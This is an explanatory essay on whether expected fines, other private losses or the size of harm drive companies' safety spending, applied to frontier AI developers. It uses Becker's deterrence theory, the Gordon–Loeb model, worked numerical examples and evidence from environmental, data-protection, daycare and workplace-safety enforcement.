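# Do expected fines decide what AI companies spend on safety?

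## The claim and three ways to read it

One view in the economics of law enforcement is that firms whose products or operations can injure other people decide how much to spend on prevention based on the penalties they expect. On this view, the size of the harm matters to them only to the extent that it affects those penalties. This is relevant to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because regulators have begun to gain powers to fine them and their products could hurt people who never bought or used them.

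A company may set its safety budget according to the harm its products could cause or the fine it expects to pay. If only fines matter, a legislator who wants safer products has to make them large and likely enough. If customers, lawsuits and managers' own moral beliefs also matter, changing the fines will affect spending less, and other measures may affect it more.

### Harm, penalty and private loss

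An externality is an effect that a decision has on people who took no part in it and that the product's price does not reflect. *Externalities*, an explainer for the International Monetary Fund (Helbling, 2017), gives the example of a polluting factory. The owner weighs the factory's own costs and profits but ignores the neighbours' poorer health, medical bills and lost tourist trade. Since the owner's costs are lower than the total cost to society, the factory produces too much. The economist Arthur Pigou proposed a tax equal to the harm done to others. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that the people affected could sometimes bargain for a solution instead, but Helbling notes that this requires clear property rights, low bargaining costs and no uncertainty or hidden information. Those conditions rarely hold for the possible victims of a future accident, because they do not know that they will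 be the ones harmed.

Suppose a courier company has a van with worn brakes (the figures here are invented). The brakes create a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious crash in the coming year, which would do €2 million of damage in total. The expected harm, the probability of an accident multiplied by the total damage it does to everyone, is €2,000. The police have a one-in-a-hundred chance of catching the van that year, and the company would then pay a €500 fine. The expected penalty, the probability of a fine multiplied by the amount the firm would actually pay, is €5. New brakes cost €400, so the company would buy them if it considered the expected harm, but not if it considered only the fine.

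When something goes wrong, a firm usually loses more than the fine. Its private loss is everything it loses, including fines, damages paid to victims, departing customers and a lower share value. If the crash would also cost the courier €150,000 in damages and cancelled contracts, the owner's expected loss rises by €150 a year, which is far more than the expected fine but still less than the price of the brakes. A firm can also face private loss when no regulator is involved. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) describes a travel agency whose chatbot gives a customer unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. The damage to its reputation gives the agency a reason to train a safer model or pay its supplier for one.

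### Safety spending and compliance spending

Safety spending is the money, staff time and computing power that a firm uses to lower the probability or size of harm. Compliance spending is what it uses to meet a legal requirement, or to show that it meets one, whether or not this reduces the risk. The two overlap, as when a hospital encrypts patient records because the law requires it.

In *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) use the sticker as their example of "symbolic" adoption and look for the same pattern in US hospitals. They matched data on more than 5,000 hospitals with 938 data breaches between 2005 and 2013. Over time, security investments prevented breaches only in hospitals that had built new information technology into their daily routines. The researchers could not observe which hospitals had done so. They inferred it statistically from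 the course of each hospital's breach risk and from traits such as size, age and ownership, so the finding depends on the accuracy of that inference. Even so, it is a reason to be cautious about any study that equates a larger budget with a safer firm.

### The strong reading: fines alone

On the strong reading, expected fines alone determine how much AI companies spend on safety. *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior* (Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan, 2005) describes the theory behind this reading, in which firms are "amoral calculators" that invest in obeying a rule only when they fear an imminent penalty larger than the cost of obeying. *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) gives a somewhat looser modern version, in which shareholders may see fines and other consequences as a "cost of doing business"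 when the profit from misconduct is expected to exceed them.

Evidence for the strong reading would show spending or behaviour changing with enforcement while the danger stays the same. Air pollution monitoring in the United States provides something close to this. To save money, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) allows many sites to measure airborne particles on only one day in six, and it publishes the dates in advance. The particles are equally harmful to people's lungs on the other five days. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) compared thirteen years of satellite observations with the monitoring schedule and found 1.6 percent less particle pollution on the measured days. The gap exceeded 7 percent when a county's recent readings had come close to the legal limit. There was no gap at sites that measured every day or after a monitor had gone out of service.

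This is good evidence that enforcement changes behaviour, but weaker evidence about firms in particular. The EPA judges whole counties, and Zou found that local authorities were 10 percent more likely to issue air-quality warnings on measured days, so the authorities probably produced part of the gap. The 1.6 percent figure also covers only pollution that someone can hold back for a day, so it misses other effects of enforcement, such as chimney filters that work all week.

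Evidence that spending rises when companies expect no fine would refute the strong reading, that only fines matter. *Motivating Management* (Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan, 2004) reports such spending, based on interviews with managers at 34 electroplating and chemical companies in Washington and Ohio. Most of the chemical companies that cared about their reputation had gone well beyond what the law required, both to manage risk and to keep the public's acceptance of their plants. Many large companies had changed their approach after the 1984 disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed an estimated 2,000 to 3,000 people and led the industry to set up a programme of self-regulation. The interviews are limited evidence, because managers have reason to describe their motives favourably. The spending also protected the companies against other losses, such as those from local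 opposition or a damaged reputation. It therefore counts against the strong reading but leaves open the broader claim that firms respond only to private loss.

A firm that sets its budget by the expected fine needs some idea of how large the fine would be. Thornton and colleagues telephoned officials at 233 US firms in industries where the EPA had recently won a serious penalty, described the offence and asked how large the fine would be. Sixty-eight officials could not say. Of those who gave a figure, 68 percent guessed too low by about a factor of ten. A firm can still act on a wrong estimate, so a second result is stronger evidence against the strong reading. Officials who thought detection and a fine likely were no more likely to report that their firm had taken environmental measures after hearing of a penalty elsewhere. However, the questions concerned a hypothetical offender, and a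 manager who considers the firm law-abiding may rate an offender's risk as high and the firm's own as negligible.

Even the assumption that people respond only to the size of a financial loss may be wrong. *Fines versus Damages* (Baumann, Friehe and Langenbach, 2020) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants could invest in preventing an accident. Some faced a fine and others faced damages, with identical monetary payoffs. Those who faced damages invested substantially more. The participants were individuals in a laboratory, so the result may not carry over to companies.

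If fines rise and a company's behavior doesn't change, that doesn't necessarily refute the strong reading. Admati and colleagues show in a formal model that shareholders can respond to a higher fine by changing the manager's pay. If misconduct is still profitable after the increase, they can give the manager a larger stake in the company, which can restore the incentive to engage in misconduct and undo much or all of the fine's effect. The company is still calculating as the strong reading assumes, even if an outside observer sees no response to the fine.

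### The moderate reading: fines among other losses

On the moderate reading, fines affect spending at the margin, alongside the other things a firm may lose. Spending should rise when enforcement becomes stricter, and also when customers leave or a competitor has a public disaster. The reading is wrong if spending stays flat when only enforcement tightens, or if nothing except enforcement ever changes it. Many findings fit between those extremes, so it is more useful to ask how much fines change spending, and in which firms.

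In the survey by Thornton and colleagues, 63 percent of firms reported that they had acted after hearing of a penalty against another company. The most common response was to review their environmental programmes (57 percent), while 32 percent had installed new equipment. Thornton and colleagues suggest that firms that act on such news without calculating the risk do so because it reminds them to check their own plants and reassures them that competitors who cheat get caught. If so, fines would affect spending even among firms that already intended to obey the law.

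Companies' response to legal penalties seems to vary with their size. Among the electroplaters, nearly all small businesses, Gunningham and colleagues found that 90 percent considered the threat of fines and prison a powerful motive for their industry. They also found that all but a few electroplaters improved their environmental practice only when regulation required it. The owner of a one-person shop lived from month to month and could not afford a fine. Legal penalties were a much smaller concern at the large chemical companies.

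More recent figures come from European cybersecurity. *NIS Investments 2025*, a study by the European Union's cybersecurity agency (Philippou, Komzaite-Kraujale and Skritaite, 2025), surveyed 1,080 professionals, mostly at large organisations. Seventy percent named regulatory compliance as a driver of their security investment over the past year, making it the most common answer. When asked what the investment had achieved, 45 percent mentioned better compliance, 41 percent stronger risk management and 35 percent faster or more accurate detection of incidents. If respondents judged their own organisations correctly, at least some of the spending prompted by regulation went to safety. But 28 percent of the organisations still took more than three months to repair critical vulnerabilities. The survey also cannot separate fear of a fine from a wish to obey the law, which is the point on which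 the strong and moderate readings differ.

### The normative reading: too little, whatever the motive

The normative reading is that firms spend less on safety than the harm warrants, whatever drives their spending. To test this, we could compare the cost of precautions that firms haven't taken with the expected harm those precautions would prevent. The courier's brakes would support this reading, because they cost €400 and would prevent €2,000 of expected harm. If the last euro that firms spend on safety already prevents less than a euro of harm, the reading is wrong.

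The reading that companies spend too little on safety can be true or false whether or not the strong reading is true. If fines decided every safety budget and also matched the harm, the budgets would be about right. A company whose founders sincerely care about safety might still spend too little.

Any such comparison needs a dollar value for harm. Viscusi points out in *The Fatal Failure of the Regulatory State* that many US agencies value each prevented death at around $9 million or more when they write rules, yet when a company breaks those rules and a worker or consumer dies, the penalty is often quite low. This shows that penalties fall short of harm. Whether safety spending also falls short depends on how much of the gap the firm's other losses fill.

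The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) argues that AI companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many AI harms fall on third parties. When someone uses an AI system to make intimate images of a person without consent, for example, the victim suffers the psychological and social harm. Companies that spend heavily on reducing risk may also fall behind faster rivals.

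Tsoy's mathematical model complicates the point about competition. One company supplies a large language model to several competing businesses, and accidents cost those businesses money through lost reputation or penalties. Competition generally leads the businesses to invest more in safety than would maximise the profit of the whole industry. The supplier may invest too little, judged by industry profit and market welfare, because it captures only part of the benefit. That standard is narrower than expected harm, and Tsoy leaves catastrophic risks out of the model.

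### Why the evidence comes from other industries

Ideally, one would test this on AI developers, but AI law has barely begun to operate. The European Union's power to fine providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). A few months of information requests cannot show how firms respond to punishment.

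Data-protection authorities, US health-privacy regulators and bank supervisors have been imposing fines for much longer. Researchers can use their records to compare what firms did before and after a penalty, and to check whether firms that were not penalized also changed. In health care, researchers can also compare detailed figures on hospitals' security spending with the breaches that followed.

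Another difficulty is that Thornton and colleagues carried out their survey more than a quarter of a century after serious enforcement of US environmental law began, when many firms took the rules for granted. They warn that it reveals little about the early years of a regulatory programme, which is the stage AI developers are in now. News of a fine may matter more at that stage.

The comparison's main weakness is that harms in these industries are frequent and survivable. The hospital data of Angst and colleagues works out to roughly one breach a year for every fifty hospitals. A regulator can estimate a risk like that from experience, and a hospital that suffers a breach normally survives to pay the fine and improve its security. Learning from failure is still expensive. Johnson, in *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?*, studied 2,386 US hospitals over five years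 and found that investment made before a breach was associated with fewer security failures than investment made in response to one, and was more cost-effective.

There is little or no record from which to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, and the company responsible might not survive to pay a fine. Evidence from the other industries is therefore more informative when it is discouraging. If fines barely change spending on preventing common, measurable harms, there is little reason to expect them to do better with a rare and enormous one, but success with data breaches would not show that they could. The comparison may also understate the effect of motives other than fines. A hospital data breach seldom damages the whole industry's reputation, while the chemical companies' response to Bhopal suggests that a disaster on that scale can change spending at firms that had no part in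 it.

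## How an expected fine sets a safety budget

The courier company only had to decide whether to replace its worn brakes, but most firms can choose from a wide range of safety budgets. Each extra dollar tends to buy less safety than the one before. For example, a warehouse's first security guard prevents more thefts than its tenth. Economists assume a firm picks the budget that minimises its costs, and from this they can work out how large a fine has to be to change what the firm spends.

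### The firm's budget and society's

Call the firm's safety spending x and the probability of an accident p(x). The probability falls as spending rises, but by less and less. If an accident happens, the firm suffers its private loss, L, which includes the average fine. Assume that the firm is risk-neutral, which means that it treats a 1 percent chance of losing $100 as equivalent to losing $1 for certain. It then chooses x to make this sum as small as possible:

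x + p(x)·L

The first term is what the firm spends on safety and the second is what it can expect to lose in accidents. Society bears the whole harm, H, so the best budget for society minimises a different sum:

x + p(x)·H

In *Crime and Punishment*, a fundamental paper in the economics of law enforcement, Becker (1968) points out that a fine only moves money from the offender to everyone else. Apart from the expense of collecting it, a fine therefore adds almost nothing to society's total costs.

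To find the lowest point of each sum, consider what one more dollar of safety spending does. It costs a dollar, and it reduces the firm's expected loss by −p′(x)·L, where p′(x) is the rate at which the probability changes as spending rises. The firm should keep spending while that reduction is worth more than a dollar, and stop when the two are equal. This gives what economists call the first-order conditions:

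−p′(x)·L = 1 for the firm

−p′(x)·H = 1 for society

If even the first dollar saves the firm less than a dollar, it spends nothing.

When the firm's expected private loss, L, is smaller than the expected harm, H, the firm stops spending on safety too early, which economists call underdeterrence. At that point, another dollar of spending would save the firm only a dollar but would prevent H/L dollars of harm. A firm that bears a third of the damage from its accidents will therefore turn down precautions that prevent almost three dollars of harm for each dollar spent.

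The firm's calculation does not include H, so a more dangerous product leads to a larger safety budget only if the extra danger also raises L or raises the chance of accidents that spending can prevent.

### A worked example

Suppose that an accident would do $100 million of harm and that its probability is p(x) = 0.1·e^(−x/2), where x is the firm's safety spending in millions of dollars and e is about 2.718. The figures are invented, and all amounts below are in millions of dollars. A firm that spends nothing on safety has a 10 percent chance of an accident, and each additional million it spends cuts the remaining risk by about 39 percent.

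For society, the first-order condition becomes 5·e^(−x/2) = 1, so x = 2·ln 5, or about 3.22. Spending that much reduces the risk of an accident from 10 percent to 2 percent.

Now suppose that the only thing the firm can lose is a fine of 40, which a regulator succeeds in imposing after one accident in four. The average fine per accident is 10, so L is 10. The first million spent on safety would reduce the firm's expected loss by only 50 cents per dollar, so the firm spends nothing. That million would have prevented up to five dollars of harm per dollar spent.

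If an accident would also cost the firm 20 in lost customers and damages, L rises to 30. The firm then spends 0.81, and the risk falls to 6.7 percent. A fine of 400, again with a probability of one in four, would raise L to 100 even if the firm lost no customers and paid no damages, and the firm would choose the same budget as society would.

| Case | Firm's loss per accident (L) | Safety budget | Risk of an accident | Budget plus expected harm |
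|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best budget for society | 100 (the whole harm) | 3.22 | 2% | 5.2 |
| Fine of 40, probability 0.25 | 10 | 0 | 10% | 10.0 |
| Same fine, plus 20 of the firm's own losses | 30 | 0.81 | 6.7% | 7.5 |
| Fine of 400, probability 0.25 | 100 | 3.22 | 2% | 5.2 |

In this example the firm spends nothing on safety until L exceeds 20. If the firm's only concern is the fine, a regulator could double the fine from 40 to 80 without changing that. The fine would still be too small to make the first dollar of safety spending worthwhile, though an observer might conclude that the firm ignores fines.

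The effect of a fine also depends on what else the firm has to lose. The fine of 40 adds nothing to the safety budget of a firm with no other losses. It adds 0.81 if the other losses are 20, but only 0.24 if they are 80, because a firm with losses of 80 already spends 2.77 without the fine. So the same model covers both the strong and the moderate reading, which differ in how much of L consists of fines. A large L from sources other than fines would fit the big chemical companies that Gunningham and colleagues interviewed.

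### Becker's rule

The fine of 400 works because it equals the harm of 100 divided by the one-in-four chance of punishment. According to a survey of public law enforcement on the legal website FindLaw, the best fine for risk-neutral offenders is the harm divided by the probability of detection, since the expected fine then equals the harm. The rule goes back to Becker, who shows that the fine should equal the harm done by one more offence when punishment is certain and costs nothing to impose. He notes that the fine should be higher if offenders may escape conviction, and he uses this to justify laws that make some offenders pay triple damages. When catching offenders is expensive, he would add that cost to the fine.

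The rule also limits how large a fine should be. If the regulator in the example doubled the fine again, to 800, the firm would spend 4.61 and the risk would fall to 1 percent, but the extra 1.39 of spending would prevent only 1 of expected harm. The regulator should also subtract the firm's other losses from the harm before setting the fine. A firm that would lose 20 from an accident anyway needs a fine of only 320, because a quarter of 320 is the remaining 80.

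For a risk-neutral firm, only the fine multiplied by its probability matters. A fine of 10,000 imposed after one accident in a hundred has the same effect as a fine of 400 after one in four, but the first fine needs fewer investigators. Becker concludes that a government could save money by making punishment very rare and very severe. At the limit, the fine would equal everything the offender owns, a result that Polinsky and Shavell credit to Becker in *Optimal use of fines and imprisonment*.

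The rule can no longer be followed at that limit. Suppose the firm in the example owns only 150. It cannot pay a larger fine, so L cannot exceed a quarter of 150, or 37.5. The firm spends 1.26 and leaves a risk of 5.3 percent, and raising the fine from 400 to 4,000 changes neither figure. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof because its assets are too small to pay for the harm it causes. Becker accepts that prison or other punishments must supplement fines when the harm exceeds the offender's resources. The problem is greatest when the possible harm is a catastrophe.

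Courts can also defeat the rule. Becker observes that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict if the punishment is very high, and that English courts in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries seldom carried out the death penalty for minor crimes, even though the law provided for it. In the example, if raising the fine from 40 to 400 made courts impose it after one accident in forty instead of one in four, L would be 10 and the budget would be zero. Regulators who hesitate to ruin a large employer could have the same effect.

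The relative effects of a fine's size and the chance of paying it are less certain in practice than the formula suggests. Becker reports that people with judicial experience commonly believe a higher chance of conviction deters more than a harsher sentence. His theory is consistent with this only if offenders like taking risks. If they dislike risk, raising the fine deters more than raising the chance of paying it by the same percentage. A cautious company would therefore respond more to the size of the fine, but the managers who make the decision may have a different attitude to risk from the owners who pay.

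### The Gordon–Loeb model and the 37 percent result

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, applied the same reasoning to computer security. In their model, a firm wants to protect a set of information, such as a customer list or a website. Someone will attack it with probability t. If the firm adds no further security, an attack will succeed with probability v, called the vulnerability. A successful attack costs the firm λ.

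Gordon and Loeb multiply t by λ and call the result L, so their L already includes the chance of an attack. Without further spending, the firm's expected loss is v·L. Spending z lowers the probability that an attack succeeds from v to S(z, v), and the firm chooses z to maximise the net benefit:

[v − S(z, v)]·L − z

This is another form of the cost-minimising problem and has the same solution, which is to spend on safety until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by one dollar.

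The model makes three assumptions about S. Information that nobody can breach stays safe whatever the firm spends. If the firm spends nothing, the probability of a successful attack remains v. More spending always lowers that probability, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. With enough spending, the firm can bring the probability as close to zero as it likes, but never all the way.

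Gordon and Loeb then examined two families of functions that meet these assumptions, S = v/(αz + 1)^β and S = v^(αz + 1), where α and β measure how productive the spending is. In both, the best budget is always less than 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the expected loss v·L, and it is often much less. When β is 1 in the first family, for example, the best budget never exceeds 25 percent of the expected loss. A firm with an expected loss of $400,000 would reach 25 percent, a budget of $100,000, if α were 0.00001.

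The result holds only if the firm is risk-neutral and already has some security in place, so that adding more involves no large start-up cost. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses, partly because few decision-makers would be risk-neutral about losses that large. The 37 percent figure therefore does not apply to the worst accidents an AI company could cause.

Gordon and Loeb left open whether the ceiling applies to every function that meets their three assumptions. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* showed that it does not. He started with a function in which spending a fixed sum removes a threat completely, then adjusted it to meet all three assumptions. The best budget could then approach 50 percent of the expected loss, or 100 percent when he relaxed a technical condition about the function's smoothness. If a firm can remove nearly all of its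 risk at a roughly constant price per unit, it makes sense to keep spending.

With the exponential function in the worked example, spending does stay within the ceiling. Society's budget of 3.22 is 32 percent of the expected harm without precautions, which is 10. The firm with an L of 30 spends 27 percent of its own expected loss of 3.

Someone could easily misuse this result, because the loss in the Gordon–Loeb model is the loss to the firm, as Farrow (2016) also describes it in *Defining Losses in the Gordon and Loeb Model*. A firm that spends 27 percent of its private loss may look prudent under the model, but in the example its budget is only 8 percent of the expected harm. A company could follow the model exactly and still spend a quarter of what society would want.

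Gordon and Loeb also found that greater danger does not always justify a larger budget. In their second family of functions, very vulnerable information is so expensive to protect that the firm does best to spend nothing on protecting it. With a potential loss of $400,000 and α at 0.00001, it pays to invest only when the vulnerability is between roughly 10 and 70 percent. A firm that spends little on the safety of its most dangerous activity may therefore be making the right choice for itself. If the harm to others is large, society may do better to stop the activity, but the model does not include that option.

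### Penalties for harm and penalties for conduct

The fines in the worked example are harm-based penalties, which a firm owes only after harm has happened. A conduct-based penalty punishes a firm for failing to meet a legal standard of care, whether or not harm follows. Each extra dollar spent on safety slightly lowers the expected loss from a harm-based penalty, whereas under a conduct-based penalty the firm's expected costs drop suddenly when it reaches the legal standard.

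Suppose the law requires the firm in the example to spend 3.22 on safety. Inspectors check one firm in four, and a firm below the standard pays a fine of 10. An accident would cost the firm another 10. If the firm spends nothing, it can expect to lose 1 from accidents and 2.5 from inspections, or 3.5 altogether. If it complies, it spends 3.22 and can expect to lose 0.2 from accidents, or 3.42 altogether. The firm therefore complies, but doing so saves it only 0.08.

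A fine of 10 for breaking the rule thus produces the same safety budget as a fine of 400 after an accident, because the firm can be fined for breaking the rule even if no accident happens, and accidents are unlikely. This makes conduct-based penalties attractive when an accident could cause more harm than the firm could pay for.

But the firm has no reason to go further than the law requires. Once it has spent 3.22, another dollar would save it only ten cents in expected accident losses. Raising the fine from 10 to 100 would not change its budget, but lowering the fine to 9 would make it abandon its precautions entirely, because breaking the rule would then be cheaper than obeying it. If the legislator had mistakenly set the standard at 1.5, the firm would spend 1.5 and leave a risk of 4.7 percent, and a larger fine would not correct the mistake.

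The legal scholar Robert Cooter developed this contrast in *Prices and Sanctions* (1984). He defines a price as payment for doing what the law permits, and a sanction as a penalty for doing what it forbids. According to a summary in the Cato Institute's archive, Cooter argued that most sanctions are more than large enough to deter most people. Moderate changes in their size or frequency therefore have little effect, while moving the line between permitted and forbidden conduct has a large effect. People respond more gradually to a price, and many change their behaviour when it rises or falls.

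Cooter advises lawmakers to use sanctions when they know how much care a firm should take but cannot measure the harm in each case, and to set a price when they can measure the harm but do not know the right level of care. With a price, the firm works out the precautions itself. He classes strict liability as a price because the firm pays for harm regardless of how careful it was, and negligence as a sanction because the firm pays only if it was careless.

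A conduct-based rule is harder to apply in practice than in the worked example, where the regulator knew that 3.22 was the right budget and could check whether the firm had spent it. Real rules usually require things that an inspector can see, such as a written plan or a particular piece of equipment. A firm that wants only to avoid the fine will spend on whatever the inspector checks. That spending may have little effect on risk, like the symbolic adoption that Angst and colleagues looked for in hospitals. Zou's air pollution study suggests how closely people can tailor their behavior to a legal limit.

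### When people read a fine as a price

Becker saw no important difference between a penalty and a price. He answered the objection that fines let people buy offences as they buy bread by saying that a prison sentence is also a price, paid in time. He mentioned a newspaper cartoon in which a police car displays a speed limit, a charge for each mile above it, and an invitation to drivers to choose the speed they can afford. Migotti (2015) argues in *Paying a Price, Facing a Fine, Counting the Cost* that although penalties and prices both attach a cost to an action, this alone does not make them equivalent, even in practice.

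The disagreement matters for safety budgets because a firm that regards a rule as an obligation may obey it even when breaking it would be profitable. If a fine leads the firm to see breaking the rule as something it can pay for, the firm could become less careful. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, observed a similar effect among parents at ten private daycare centres in Haifa, Israel.

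The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay behind when parents arrived late. For the first four weeks, the researchers counted the late arrivals. At the start of the fifth week, six centres chosen at random announced a fine of 10 shekels per child, then about $2.70, for parents who were at least ten minutes late. The other four centres introduced no fine. At the start of the seventeenth week, the six centres withdrew the fine without explanation, and the researchers kept counting until the end of the twentieth.

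Before the fine, the six centres averaged 8 late arrivals each per week. The average was about 16 while the fine was in force and about 19 in the four weeks after it was removed. At the four centres without a fine, the average fell from 10 to about 9 and then about 8.

Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, repeated the experiment over 18 weeks and recorded each family separately. Lateness again rose after the fine began, and rose further after the fine ended. The increase was largest among families who had often been late before.

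The fine in Haifa was only 10 shekels, when a babysitter cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour and a parking ticket cost 75. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a very large fine might have stopped parents from coming late. Their preferred explanation is that the fine gave parents information about the consequences of lateness. Nothing in the contract covered lateness, so a parent who was often late could imagine serious consequences, such as the centre expelling the child. Parents inferred from the fine that 10 shekels was the worst that would happen. They tested this over several weeks, found it was true, and had no reason to change their minds when the fine ended.

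This explanation fits the cost-minimising model surprisingly well. In the model's terms, the announcement of a fine lowered the parents' estimate of L. A company could likewise lower its estimate after the first penalties under a new law. If it had feared losing its licence over a serious violation and then saw a competitor pay a modest fine, it might reasonably spend less on safety, even if its moral attitude hadn't changed.

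Parents collecting small children are very different from a company with a legal department, and other fines have worked as the standard theory predicts. Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote (2001), in *The Response to Fines and Probability of Detection*, found that drivers ran far fewer red lights when the fine or the chance of being caught went up. Some of their data also came from Israel, so the daycare result is unlikely to be peculiar to that country. A more plausible explanation is that the drivers already knew that running a red light was illegal and carried a fine. They learned from the increase only that the offence had become more expensive, while the new daycare fine changed what parents believed about the rules. This difference suggests that a small first penalty in a new field of law is more likely to backfire than an increase in an established one.

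### Whether firms calculate like this

One objection to the model is that firms do not set their budgets by solving equations. Willemson writes that most decisions about information security still rest on heuristics and experience, though he offers no survey to support this. Gordon and Loeb concede that there is no simple way to determine the probability of an attack or a system's vulnerability, and that very large losses are also hard to estimate. Their model also ignores conflicts of interest between senior managers and the security chief, who may want a larger budget than the firm needs. A manager who expects to leave within two years may not care about an accident five years away.

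Becker replies that his approach requires only that people commit fewer offences when the expected cost rises, not that they have perfect knowledge or calculate instantly. In the same way, a manager who has never heard of a first-order condition may still approve more safety spending after the lawyers warn of a larger fine. The model can therefore be right about the direction of the change even if no one in the company would recognise the figure of 3.22.

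This defence is weaker for firms that set budgets by habit, such as by matching competitors' spending or adding a few percent to last year's figure. Such a firm may ignore a gradual increase in fines and then react strongly to a single accident. Johnson's hospital study shows that some spending follows accidents. A firm that had already found its best budget would increase it after an accident only if the accident taught it something about the risk or the cost. Hospitals may well have learned something, so the pattern does not prove that they had failed to calculate their best budget.

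Wrong estimates can matter as much as a failure to optimise. In the worked example, a firm that underestimated the fine tenfold, as many of the officials in the survey by Thornton and colleagues did, would mistake the fine of 400 for 40. It would then spend nothing on safety, even if it minimised its costs perfectly based on that estimate.

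## The maximum fine, the likely fine and the fine firms expect

The firm in the worked example knew how often the regulator would fine it and how much it would pay. Real companies can look up only the statutory maximum, which is also the figure news reports about a new law tend to quote. The expected penalty is usually much smaller. Managers don't know the expected penalty, so they act on what they believe it is, called the perceived penalty. A higher maximum fine affects safety spending only if it changes this belief.

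### From the maximum to the expected penalty

A regulator can only fine violations it finds out about. In 2016, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state counterparts carried out 75,000 inspections. The economist Matthew Johnson (2017), in a draft of *Regulation by Shaming*, notes that these covered less than 1 percent of the workplaces that have to follow workplace safety rules. Even when regulators detect violations, most seek formal penalties for only a small share and handle the rest with warnings and repeat inspections, according to Thornton and colleagues.

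When a regulator proposes a fine, the firm can dispute the amount, offer to cooperate in return for a discount, or appeal to a court. Disputes and appeals can take years, and a fine due in three years costs a firm less than one due today, because it can use the money in the meantime. If the law allows insurance against fines, the firm may lose only the premium and whatever the policy excludes. Insurance weakens the incentive to take care, unless the insurer charges careful firms less.

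Together, these steps can make the expected penalty a tiny fraction of the maximum. Suppose the maximum fine is 4 percent of turnover, or €40 million for a company with a turnover of €1 billion (the other figures are invented). The regulator learns of half of all violations, opens a formal case for one in five of those, and imposes a fine in half of its cases, so the chance of a fine is 5 percent. It typically proposes €10 million, and the company's lawyers reduce this to €2 million. The expected penalty is then €100,000, or 1/400 of the maximum. If the company pays three years later and could earn 10 percent a year until then, the expected penalty is worth about €75,000 today.

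### British Airways and Marriott

In two British cases, the final fine was much smaller than the one first announced. Both cases arose under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data-protection law, which still applied in the United Kingdom in 2020. It allows fines of up to 4 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

In July 2019 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, announced that it intended to fine British Airways £183.39 million for a breach affecting more than 400,000 customers. According to White & Case's *UK ICO fines BA £20m for data breach*, this was the largest penalty ever announced for a data-protection violation in the EU. In October 2020 the ICO imposed £20 million, about 11 percent of that figure. Hunton Privacy Blog's *ICO Fines Marriott International £18.4 Million for Security Breach* (2020)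 gives the fine the ICO proposed for the hotel group Marriott in July 2019 as £99,200,396, so the final fine was also more than 80 percent lower.

The pandemic, which had badly hurt airlines and hotels by then, explains little of Marriott's reduction. ITPro's *Marriott International fined £18.4m for 2014 data breach* reports that the ICO first considered a revised figure of £28 million, cut this by 20 percent to £22.4 million, and then took off another £4 million under its Covid-19 policy. About £71 million of the £81 million reduction therefore came before either discount. Faegre Drinker's *Marriott Cyberattack Fine Reduced as ICO Shifts Penalty Policy* (2020) attributes the overall cut to cooperation, mitigating factors and a change in the ICO's method, which had relied heavily on turnover. In the airline's case, Clifford Chance's *ICO announces significantly reduced GDPR fine for British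 Airways* (2020) emphasises the arguments a company can make before the decision.

Two early cases can't establish a typical discount, and £20 million was by far the largest fine the ICO had ever issued. But a rival airline that relied on the announced figure in 2019 would have overestimated the fine ninefold. After the Marriott decision, Ann Bevitt, a partner at the law firm Cooley, said it remained to be seen whether a second large reduction would encourage organisations to be less strict about following the GDPR (*ICO slashes Marriott breach fine to £18.4m*, Computer Weekly).

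### What firms remember about other firms' fines

Companies also learn from penalties against others, though they don't seem to follow them closely. In the survey by Thornton and colleagues, 89 percent of officials could remember at least one fine against another company, but only 42 percent recognised an EPA case from their own industry when the interviewer described it.

The fines that officials in the survey remembered were unusually large. Two-thirds of those who gave a figure named $100,000 or more, while the median penalty in Louisiana, where regulators fined 31 companies in a single year, was $16,750. News coverage may explain part of the difference. Thornton and colleagues checked forty EPA press releases and found that only ten had received wide coverage, which generally required a fine of more than $4 million or a very long prison sentence.

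Although they remembered large fines, most officials guessed far too low when estimating the fine for a specific offence. They took the chance of getting caught much more seriously, and the median official put it at 70 percent for a serious violation. Someone who believes a fine is 70 percent likely but underestimates its size tenfold arrives at the same expected penalty as someone who knows the size and puts the chance at 7 percent. The survey has no true detection rate, so it can't show whether the perceived penalty was too high or too low overall.

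Officials who could describe particular cases were more likely to report that their firm had acted on news of a penalty. This could mean that vivid examples lead firms to act, but officials at firms that already take the environment seriously may simply remember more cases.

### Press releases about workplace safety

Matthew Johnson's study provides better evidence of cause and effect. Under a common rule OSHA adopted in May 2009, its regional offices would send a press release to local newspapers and trade publications when an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. OSHA did not make the cutoff public, so employers had no reason to stay just below it.

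A workplace with penalties of $41,000 is probably much like one with penalties of $39,000, but it is more likely to appear in the local newspaper. Johnson therefore took workplaces on either side of the cutoff and compared later inspections of other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres of them.

In the 2017 draft, inspectors found an average of 0.45 fewer violations at the neighbours of workplaces just above the cutoff than at the neighbours of those just below it. OSHA's offices did not follow the rule strictly, so crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points. Dividing 0.45 by 0.26 gives the effect of an actual press release, about 1.7 fewer violations, or 73 percent of the average of 2.36 at the neighbours of workplaces below the cutoff. The improvement lasted for the three years that Johnson followed but did not extend to other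 industries. Inspections prompted by deaths or serious injuries also became less common, though these are rare, so the estimate is less precise.

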